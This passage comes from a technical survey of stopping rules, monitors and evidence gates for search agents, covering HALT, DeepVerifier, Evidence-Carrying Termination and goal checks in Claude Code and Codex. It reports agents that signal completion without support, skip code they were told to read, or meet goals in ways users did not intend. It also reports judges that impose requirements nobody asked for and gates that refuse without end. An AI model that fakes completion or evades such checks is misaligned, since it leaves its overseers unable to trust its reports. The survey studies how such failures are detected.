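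| Test | Wrong answers turned right | Right answers turned wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, small collection | 40 | 31 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, small collection | 15 | 30 |
| MuSiQue, small collection | 6 | 9 |
| HotpotQA, all of Wikipedia | 5 | 7 |

Continuing corrected 66 answers and spoiled 77. The small-collection HotpotQA runs made about 2,560 searches after HALT's stopping point, for a net gain of nine right answers. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, the gain was about 0.007 per search. By the same measure, the forced runs on the 511 flagged questions gained at least 0.04 per search, even if every run used all eight searches. The two figures come from agents of different sizes, so the comparison is rough. But a search with a penalty of 0.05, like a check in the earlier worked example, would clearly not be worthwhile after full coverage.

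In the much harder test on all of Wikipedia, the agent often failed to find the evidence, and its accuracy fell from 30.6% to 10.9%. HALT stopped only 6.4% of runs, compared with 67.6% on the small collection, and saved 4% of searches. The answers at those 64 stops were right by exact match 39.1% of the time. Full coverage therefore made a right answer much more likely, but most of these answers were still wrong.

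With generated claims, HALT stopped only three of 125 runs on Bamboogle, another set of multi-step questions. It rarely stops a run by mistake in these conditions because it rarely stops any run. Roh and Han tested only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and nearly all the HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA questions had just two steps. A BrowseComp question with ten constraints would need many more claims, and one poor claim could keep HALT from stopping.

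### Current answers and final answers

Stopping improves accuracy only when the current answer is more likely to be right than the answer the agent would end with. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show that a forecast of the final result isn't enough to decide whether to stop. Suppose two runs each have a 50% chance of ending in a right answer. If the current answer is 75% likely to be right in the first run and 25% likely in the second, the first should stop and the second should continue, although the forecast is the same. A critic that learns to predict failure from the outcomes of past runs, like the one Vasudev and colleagues trained, therefore also needs an estimate of how likely the current answer is to be right.

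Zhou and colleagues measured how often continuing corrected a wrong answer and how often it lost a right one, in models that solved mathematics problems without searching. In one test, they took 379 points at which a small model had the right answer and let it continue four times from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. All four continuations kept the right answer in 348 cases, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. Because every case began with a right answer, this test could not measure corrections.

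Their other test separates the effect of continuing from the effect of difficult questions. Let $A(T)$ be 1 if a run's answer after $T$ tokens is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $\tau$ be the length of the run and $M(T)$ the average of $A(T)$ over runs that have lasted at least $T$ tokens. Between two budgets $T<T'$, accuracy changes by:

$$M(T')-M(T)=\underbrace{E[A(T')-A(T)\mid\tau\ge T']}_{\text{same runs, changed answers}}+\underbrace{E[A(T)\mid\tau\ge T']-E[A(T)\mid\tau\ge T]}_{\text{different runs remaining}}$$

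For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished runs fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The runs that continued improved by 20.0 points. Accuracy fell only because easy problems finished and left the group, which lowered the group's accuracy by 24.4 points. The early exit of easy problems could also help explain why accuracy is lower among long search runs.

The possible gain from stopping earlier was small. Using the right answers to stop each run at its best point would have added 2.5 points for this model and 1.8 for a smaller one. It would also have saved about 39% of the tokens.

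Stopping at a moment of doubt can be worse than continuing. Zhou and colleagues inserted a false statement into the smaller model's reasoning that it had made an error and that a particular wrong answer was correct. The model then answered correctly 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately and 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue. A mathematics model can recover by redoing the calculation, but a search agent often has to find another page to check a fact.

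Forcing a model to keep reasoning also does little to help when it isn't in the middle of an error. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a rule that kept models thinking until they reached a certainty threshold or a token limit. The rule made little difference to a 14-billion-parameter model and could lower the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Repeated review

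Search agents can abandon correct answers when a reviewer asks them to try again. Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* with a reviewer called DeepVerifier. It summarizes the agent's run, checks for common errors, and searches for answers to a few follow-up questions. It then scores the agent's answer from 1 to 4. If the score is 1 or 2, the agent tries again using DeepVerifier's feedback.

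The table shows accuracy for an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Rounds of review | GAIA | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.2% | 5% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 10% |
| 4 | 60.1% | 9% |
| 6 | 58.9% | 9% |
| 10 | 58.9% | 9% |

Only the early rounds helped. The decline on GAIA after round four is only about two questions out of 165, so it could be chance. But Wan and colleagues also tracked changes to individual answers. At first, more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but the corrections soon became rare while the losses continued throughout.

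The losses come from the reviewer's own mistakes. Judging by its reported error rates, DeepVerifier rejected 30 of 42 wrong answers and 10 of 48 right ones in a separate test. Vasudev and colleagues' condition for a helpful intervention applies to each round. For example, a round that corrects 10% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones helps only if fewer than two thirds of the answers are right. That limit falls as the easily corrected errors disappear. An agent that is usually right therefore needs a more careful reviewer than one that is usually wrong.

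### Whether the agent accepts a correction

Repeating a question is a poor substitute for giving the model new evidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) followed 81 trivia questions that a 7-billion-parameter model had answered wrongly twice. Continuing the chat had corrected only three answers by the tenth turn, and starting a fresh chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer in a message corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. The selection favored questions that were hard for the model, so the test provides little evidence about errors that a second look would fix.

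An agent can also keep its old answer after receiving the evidence. Pagadala and colleagues tested this without search tools. They recorded a wrong answer each model had given from memory, then showed the model passages containing the right answer, either with or without its wrong answer earlier in the conversation. In one version, the wrong answer appeared as the model's own confident statement. In another, a user insisted on it and asked for confirmation.

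| Model | Questions | Own earlier answer: right answers lost, gained | User insists: right answers lost, gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 285 | 10, 10 | 19, 9 |
| Nemotron | 523 | 102, 18 | 179, 7 |
| Gemma | 542 | 7, 1 | 14, 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 493 | 17, 7 | 67, 5 |

Nemotron lost 16.1 points of accuracy when it had an earlier answer of its own, while three other models were hardly affected. A strong tendency to stick with early answers is therefore a fault of particular models, and developers can test for it. When the user insisted, gpt-oss-120b declined to answer more often than it agreed.

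With search tools, these agents also had to find and read the decisive text. When a wrong answer was already in the conversation, increasing the results per search from five to 20 raised the share of gold documents retrieved by 8.6 points, but the agents didn't open gold documents more often. Accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than 5 points.

### Resuming or starting again

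An agent that continues from a wrong conclusion keeps all the reasoning that led to it. Liang and colleagues compared ways to handle this on LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 questions about recently published facts. They either restarted failed runs by two agents from the question or resumed them just before the step where an auditing model placed the critical error. The resumed runs received either a general hint to reconsider or specific advice on what to do differently.

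| Treatment of failed runs | Kimi K2.6 runs corrected | Quest-35B runs corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Start again, no advice | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| Resume with a general hint | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Resume with SearchAuditor's advice | 17.4% | 10.3% |

Specific advice corrected about twice as many runs as starting again. Two other auditing methods also wrote specific advice, but their corrections did no better, or only marginally better, than a fresh start. Resuming is therefore worthwhile only with a good diagnosis, but even with GPT-5.5, SearchAuditor located the critical error exactly in fewer than half of its test cases.

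Every run in this experiment had already failed, so the advice couldn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. In ordinary use, a monitor couldn't be limited to failed runs and would sometimes send a correct agent back to work. The gains in the table are therefore an upper estimate of what a monitor would achieve in ordinary use.

Some agents start again but keep their earlier answers for comparison, so a worse later answer doesn't automatically replace a better one. In *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), the agent checks each candidate, clears its context and can use the remaining budget to look for others. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a system that checks each proposed answer and then decides whether to continue, change direction or restart. At the end, a language model chooses among the verified candidates. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search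 with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reports large gains for open models when a verifier chooses the final answer.

### Exploring rival paths

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, go further and keep several lines of search open at once. Their method, the Budget-Aware Value Tree, treats each state of the search as a node in a tree. After each action, the model acts as a critic and estimates how much progress the action made, $\Delta$. The new state's value is the previous state's value plus $\Delta$, within fixed bounds. That value determines what to do next:

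- If it has reached a set threshold, answer.
- If it has not risen, widen the search by trying a different direction.
- If it has risen but is still below the threshold, go deeper in the same direction.

The method chooses which node to extend at random, but favours those with higher values. If $r$ is the share of the budget that remains, the probability of choosing node $i$ is:

$$P(i)=\frac{V_i^{1/r}}{\sum_j V_j^{1/r}}$$

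Suppose the branch for novelist A has a value of 0.6 and the one for novelist B has 0.3. With the full budget remaining, the method extends B's branch a third of the time. With a quarter of the budget left, the exponent is 4 and B's chance falls to about 6%. The method therefore explores rival branches mostly at the start and later concentrates on the leading one.

After finding a first answer, the method updates each node's value by averaging it with the values of the nodes below it, and keeps exploring until the budget runs out. It then returns the answer with the highest value. If the budget is nearly gone and there is no answer yet, it forces one from the most promising branch.

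Li and colleagues compared the tree search with a majority vote over several independent searches, using four sets of multi-step questions. With gpt-oss-20b and a limit of five tool calls, the tree search averaged 33.8% accuracy and the vote averaged 19.4%. The vote needed 20 calls to reach 33.4%. Some of the difference at five calls may come from the forced answer, because the vote counted only runs that had finished.

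Exploring more paths did not help by itself. The next table shows the results of adding the parts one at a time, with a limit of ten tool calls.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Independent searches with a vote | 26.8% |
| Tree, extending nodes at random | 21.5% |
| Tree with the critic's values | 30.9% |
| Tree with values and budget | 38.8% |

A random tree search spread its few calls over too many poor directions and did worse than the vote. The critic accounted for the improvement, so the method depends on a model's ability to judge its own progress. The critic might have rated the Uttarakhand branch highly, since GLM 5.1 made each new clue seem to fit. Li and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough budget, the search will almost certainly reach an answer, but they don't prove that the answer will be right. The comparison has no version that stops at the first answer,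 so it can't show how often further searching corrected or spoiled an answer.

### Conditions for continuing

For a monitor deciding whether to send an agent back to search, the evidence supports five conditions:

- A needed fact is still missing, and some available source could supply it. Once HALT had matched every claim, further searches changed about as many answers for the worse as for the better.
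- The next search could count against the candidate. "Novelists with a composer sibling" can turn up a rival to A, while "A musical family" mostly returns pages about A.
- The agent will read what it finds and can give up its earlier answer. A developer can test this by placing a wrong answer and the decisive passage in the same conversation.
- The earlier answer remains available for comparison, so that a later one has to be better supported to replace it.
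- Enough budget remains to find a rival and check it.

The Uttarakhand run had the budget and the missing facts, but apparently never ran a search that could have turned up evidence against its candidate. Its mistake depended on one reading of the border clue. A monitor could have asked the agent to search under the other reading, in which the state was in the United States, before accepting an answer that required unusual interpretations of the remaining clues.

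## Gates that refuse an answer without evidence

An agent can ignore a monitor that only gives advice, as agents with LiveLedger often did. With a gate, the harness releases the answer only if a separate check accepts it.

The strictest gates use no language model. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, calls one such design Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT). The agent submits its answer with a list of the tool results meant to support each part, and an ordinary program checks whether they do.

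### Contract, ledger and certificate

ECT uses three records:

- The contract lists the values that a finished answer must contain. It also states which entity and period the evidence must concern, how many tool results the agent must cite, and which calculations it may use. The agent can't write or change the contract during a run.
- The ledger holds a receipt for each tool result. A receipt gives the call, whether it succeeded, the value it returned and what that value concerns. Trusted software, the adapter, writes the receipts. The Epistemic Ledger records judgments about constraints, whereas this one records results.
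- The certificate is the agent's proposal. Each claim in it has the form (required value, proposed answer, receipts, calculation).

The program then checks that:

1. The certificate belongs to this task and this ledger.
2. It covers every required value and adds nothing the contract forbids.
3. Every cited receipt exists and comes from a successful, validated call.
4. The receipts concern the right entity and period, and there are as many as the contract requires.
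5. The contract permits the calculation.
6. Repeating the calculation from the receipts gives the proposed answer, within a set tolerance.

If any check fails, the program returns "continue" with codes for the reasons. The calculations come from a fixed list that includes sums, differences, ratios and rankings, so the agent can't submit its own code.

Suppose a user asks how many years after birth novelist B won the national prize. The contract requires one number, calculated as a difference between two receipts about B, one for each year. The ledger contains:

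| Receipt | Concerns | Attribute | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Novelist B | Birth year | 1921 |
| r2 | Novelist A | Birth year | 1918 |
| r3 | Novelist B | Prize year | 1964 |

The agent submits this certificate:

$$(\text{years from birth to prize},\ 43,\ \{r3, r1\},\ \text{difference})$$

Both receipts exist and concern B, the contract permits a difference, and 1964 − 1921 = 43, so the program accepts the answer. It would refuse if the agent cited r2, which concerns A, cited r4, which doesn't exist, or wrote 45 instead of 43. The codes identify which of these errors the agent needs to repair.

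### Planted faults

Liu first tested ECT on 36 synthetic tasks, such as lookups, totals, rankings and comparisons over time. Each task had one sound finished run and eight altered copies, each with one fault:

- The agent signals completion without the required claims.
- The evidence concerns another entity.
- A tool error hides beneath an apparently successful call.
- The entity or date is wrong.
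- Part of the answer is missing.
- The agent changes a value after retrieving it.
- The agent cites a result that doesn't exist.
- The agent repeats a call although it has a way to recover.

A perfect gate would accept the 36 sound runs and refuse the 288 faulty ones.

| Check | Faulty runs accepted, of 288 | Sound runs held back, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's completion signal | 252 | 0 |
| The agent's check of its own work | 252 | 0 |
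| Existing critic | 252 | 0 |
| Language model reading the whole trajectory | 56 | 18 |
| Comparison with the right answer | 144 | 0 |
| ECT | 0 | 0 |

The existing critic, which comes from agent software that Liu inspected, is a weak baseline because shortcuts in its code decided every case without using a language model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the whole trajectory, is a fairer comparison. It accepted 19% of the faulty runs and held back half of the sound ones. If the agent lost every answer that Gemini held back, then under the costs in the earlier worked example, the check would be worthwhile only for candidates with about a 35% to 58% chance of being right.

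No real gate could compare results with the right answer, but the row for that comparison helps to interpret the others. Half of the faulty runs passed it, apparently because their faults damaged the support for the answer but left the answer itself right. Liu calls every accepted faulty run an "unsafe completion", even if its answer is right.

### Live runs

In the second study, agents continued from a checkpoint and could react to a refusal. Half of the checkpoints already had full support, and the other half lacked some support that the agent could still recover. In each run, the agent could make up to four decisions and three further tool calls. The main results cover 22 new tasks, with three runs from each checkpoint under each gate.

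| Gate | Unsupported stops, of 66 incomplete starts | Supported answers, of all 132 runs | Sound answers held back, of 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing critic | 47 | 84 | 0 |
| Critic with its controller | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| Language model reading the whole trajectory | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| ECT | 0 | 97 | 0 |

The controller, the software around the critic, makes one attempt at recovery when a run is stuck. ECT produced five more supported answers than the controller, but the difference could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from 0 to 9 percentage points. The result does show that ECT reduced the number of supported answers only slightly, if at all.

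The gate's effect is clearer in the 66 runs with incomplete starts. Neither ECT nor the controller held back any of the 66 sound answers, so the remaining supported answers must have come from the incomplete starts. The controller therefore ended the incomplete starts with 26 supported answers and 40 unsupported ones, while ECT ended them with 31 supported answers and 35 runs with no accepted answer. ECT mostly replaced unsupported answers with no answer, which is worthwhile only if an unsupported answer does real harm.

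On average, each ECT run took 0.9 more decision turns and 2.3 more seconds than a controller run, used about 4,650 more tokens, and cost a quarter of a cent more. ECT used roughly 15,000 extra tokens, or just under one cent, for each unsupported stop it prevented.

### How much follows by construction

ECT's zeros follow largely from its design. If the contract states the right requirements and the adapter records results accurately, the program can't accept an answer without support, because it accepts only when every check passes. Liu also matched the planted faults to ECT's checks. ECT accepted all 36 incomplete answers without the check for missing parts, and all 36 altered values without the recalculation. Removing the scope check let through only 12 of the 36 matching faults, because other checks caught the rest.

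The study therefore shows that the program does what its specification requires, but gives little evidence about faults that nobody anticipated. The live runs did include three fault types absent from the first study. In 18 runs with these faults, ECT made no unsupported stops, while the controller made six, but these faults also broke the terms of the contract.

The other results could have turned out differently. ECT did not refuse many sound answers over small errors in the certificate, and agents were able to repair refused ones. However, the evidence comes from one model setup and clean synthetic data.

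### Sources and requirements

ECT shows that an answer follows from the recorded results, but not that the results are true. An agent could cite the false trade review from the *DRNOISE* tests in a valid certificate, and the gate would accept it. A contract that required two receipts would help only if the second source were independent of the first.

Web pages also make the adapter's job much harder. The tools in these studies returned results that software could label by entity and date, but a web page is prose, and recognizing that a sentence gives B's birth year would probably take a language model. If the model misread the page, as the Epistemic Ledger's evaluator misread a wedding notice, it would write a receipt that looked valid.

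The contract may also be incomplete. For the original novelist question, it would need to include all four facts. It couldn't name the novelist in advance, so it would also need to require every receipt to be about the person the certificate names. If the contract's writer forgot the sibling, ECT would accept novelist A.

Leaving this job to a model is risky. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) found that models judged too many criteria to be checkable by a program, and that they tended to make the same mistakes on the difficult ones. The agent data came from a single credit agent with 73 criteria, so the direction of the error is more certain than its size. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a compromise in which models break an answer into claims, propose checks and challenge each other's lists, but cannot award a pass. This process would still miss any requirement that none of the models thinks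 of.

### Language models as gates

A language-model critic suits web search better than a fixed program because it can read prose and doesn't need a typed contract. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined the errors such judges make when they check agents' work against a list of criteria. Some judges treated partial evidence as full support, which would let unsupported answers through a gate. Others added requirements that weren't on the list, which could keep an agent searching for something the user never asked for.

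Critics also have trouble noticing omissions. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models given a generic prompt detected 31% of missing premises in chains of reasoning, and models given a list of error types to look for detected 79%. With either prompt, they raised false alarms on 20% of sound chains. With a prompt aimed at omissions, they detected 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. A critic told only to check the answer may therefore miss a constraint that the agent never mentioned. Giving the critic a list of the constraints should help.

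### VeriTrace

Some gates check only whether the agent has found anything on each topic. *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses such a gate in a system that writes long research reports. The system plans a report as a graph whose nodes are topics and whose links are questions to research. A topic is unknown while it has no findings, partial once it has any, and known when the findings meet its core criteria.

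When the planning model tries to finish, the software refuses if any topic is still unknown and returns a list of those topics. The model must then research them or delete them as irrelevant, but it can't delete a topic the user named. A confirmed absence of public information counts as a finding, so a fact that appears on no page needn't block the report.

One finding is enough to pass the gate, even if most of a topic's criteria remain open. If the topic were novelist A's family, a sentence about A's parents would pass the gate without settling the sibling constraint. Zhao and colleagues tested a version without the component that compares new findings with the open criteria. It made 41% as many searches as the full system and scored 1.8 points lower on report quality, because the planner failed to track what was missing and finished early. The gate apparently remained in place, so it did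 not prevent early stopping on its own. No version removed only the gate, so its contribution is unknown.

After 70 minutes, the system refuses new searches and deletes every unknown topic, so the next attempt to finish succeeds. This prevents endless refusal, but only by removing the requirement. The report's writer works from the graph, which no longer shows those topics as gaps. If the system kept them in the graph, labelled "not found" for example, the writer could tell the reader what is missing.

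### Criteria that agents set for themselves

*Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Salesforce system that prepares reports about potential customers, with one agent for each step of the work. Before searching, each agent writes its own completion criteria, a list of what it must find. For a customer's organizational structure, the list might include the relevant teams, key roles, reporting lines and decision-makers. The agent then searches until it judges that it has met the criteria.

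The tests covered ten customers and used a checklist of 124 questions.

| Measure | With criteria | Without criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with highly usable answers | 82.1% | 73.7% |
| Average coverage, out of 5 | 4.31 | 4.02 |
| Calls to public search | 327 | 224 |
| Calls to internal search | 90 | 64 |

Agents with criteria searched much more and produced better reports. Choubey and colleagues did not test agents that searched as much without criteria, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the criteria and how much from the extra searching. Versions without the initial outline, or without a step to review it, scored lower still, which suggests that deciding early what the report needs also matters.

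These criteria don't form a true gate, because the agent both writes them and decides whether it has met them. If it overlooks a requirement at the start, it has no reason to check for that requirement at the end.

### Goal conditions in coding tools

Two commercial coding agents let the user write the condition instead. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes the version in Claude Code. The user states a condition, such as that all tests in a folder pass. After each turn, a second model, by default one of the small Haiku models, reads the condition and the conversation and returns one of three verdicts:

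- Not yet met: the agent continues, with the second model's reason as guidance.
- Met: the goal ends as achieved.
- Impossible: the goal ends as failed, with a reason.

The second model can't run commands or open files, so it judges only what the conversation contains. Anthropic advises users to choose one measurable end state and say how the agent should prove it. For a search agent, "quote a source for each of the four facts, all about the same person" would be a better condition than "find the right novelist", because it gives the second model something to check. Developers who want a more independent check can use Anthropic's "agent hook", in which the checking model reads files and uses tools itself.

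In the Codex version, the working model checks its own work under strict instructions, without a second model. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, it must compare the objective with concrete evidence, such as test results, before it marks the goal complete. This check therefore depends more on the working model's judgment.

*How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits used the Codex feature. Its engineers warn that an agent can satisfy any stated outcome in ways the user didn't intend. Codex tended to skip parts of a codebase even when they told it to read everything, so they built a program to record which lines Codex had read. Like ECT's ledger, this record doesn't depend on the agent's account. In their work on the Rust compiler, each suspected bug also had to pass two judges, the second a different model, before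 a person reviewed it.

### When the agent and the judge share errors

A second judge is less useful if it accepts the agent's own mistakes. In the earlier worked example, a pass raised a candidate's probability of being correct from 50% to 83%. If the judge shares the agent's sources and habits and accepts 60% of its wrong answers instead of 20%, a pass raises that probability to only 61%. A developer should therefore measure how often the judge accepts this agent's actual errors, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends, rather than rely on the judge's overall accuracy.

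Using a different model helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models that shared a developer or base architecture. They were also more correlated between more accurate models, so this correlation may increase as models improve.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. But the pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from that model's ability rather than its independence. A weaker outside model did no better than Opus 4.6.

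*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that choosing judges from different model families made their errors less correlated, but the judges still accepted some of the same false claims. In one comparison, they jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* reports an average overlap of only 16.1% between the errors of three leading judges on research tasks. This seems to suggest the opposite, but a low overlap doesn't prove independence, because two independent judges that each err on 20% of items would share about 11% of their combined errors by chance.

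The sources matter as well as the model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* concludes that a judge adds most when it reads evidence the agent did not use. A critic can find such evidence with its own search tool, but not by only rereading the trajectory.

### Endless refusal and the exit without an answer

Any gate can keep refusing an answer that the agent can't support, for example because no page states a required fact. A gate with HALT's rule would have refused nearly every answer in the test on all of Wikipedia. Vague conditions cause a similar problem. When Trail of Bits engineers used the goal "find bugs in" a named project, Codex couldn't tell when it was done and kept reporting bugs that didn't matter.

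The simplest remedy is a limit on refusals. According to Anthropic, Claude Code overrides a check that has blocked the agent eight times in a row with no tool call in between. This ends repeated refusals when the agent makes no tool calls, but it doesn't end a useless search, because every query is a tool call. A user can limit the search by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition.

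When an agent stops without an answer, it is more useful if it explains why. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes a fixed number of refusals for each check, after which the agent abstains and reports the failed check and the evidence behind it. Afoud and Wu tested part of this design on difficult MuSiQue questions with an 8-billion-parameter model. Without checks, the agent hit a limit on all ten questions without answering any. With checks and no separate planning step, it answered eight and abstained on two. The pilot had only 47 runs, and changes to the agent's loop may explain part of the improvement.

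The systems in this section handle an unmet requirement quite differently:

| System | What decides | What it requires | Exit if the requirement stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECT | A fixed program | Valid support for every required value | A separate rule can declare the run stuck |
| VeriTrace | A fixed program | One finding per topic | A time limit deletes the open topics |
| Choubey and colleagues | The working agent | Criteria it set at the start | None described |
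| Claude Code | A second model | The user's condition | A verdict of "impossible", or a turn limit |
| Codex | The working model | The user's condition | A report of what blocks progress, or a budget limit |
| VReAct | A program, then optionally a model | The specification for each stage | An abstention that names the failed check |

Abstentions need their own check, or an agent could abstain to avoid a difficult question. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) explicitly allows abstention on unanswerable questions, but the model that manages the evidence also decides when to abstain. ECT treats an abstention like any other claim. In its tasks with missing data, the agent has to cite only empty results, and the program confirms that they are empty. A search gate could do the same for novelist A by accepting "could not confirm a composer sibling"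 only if the ledger shows a search for A's siblings.
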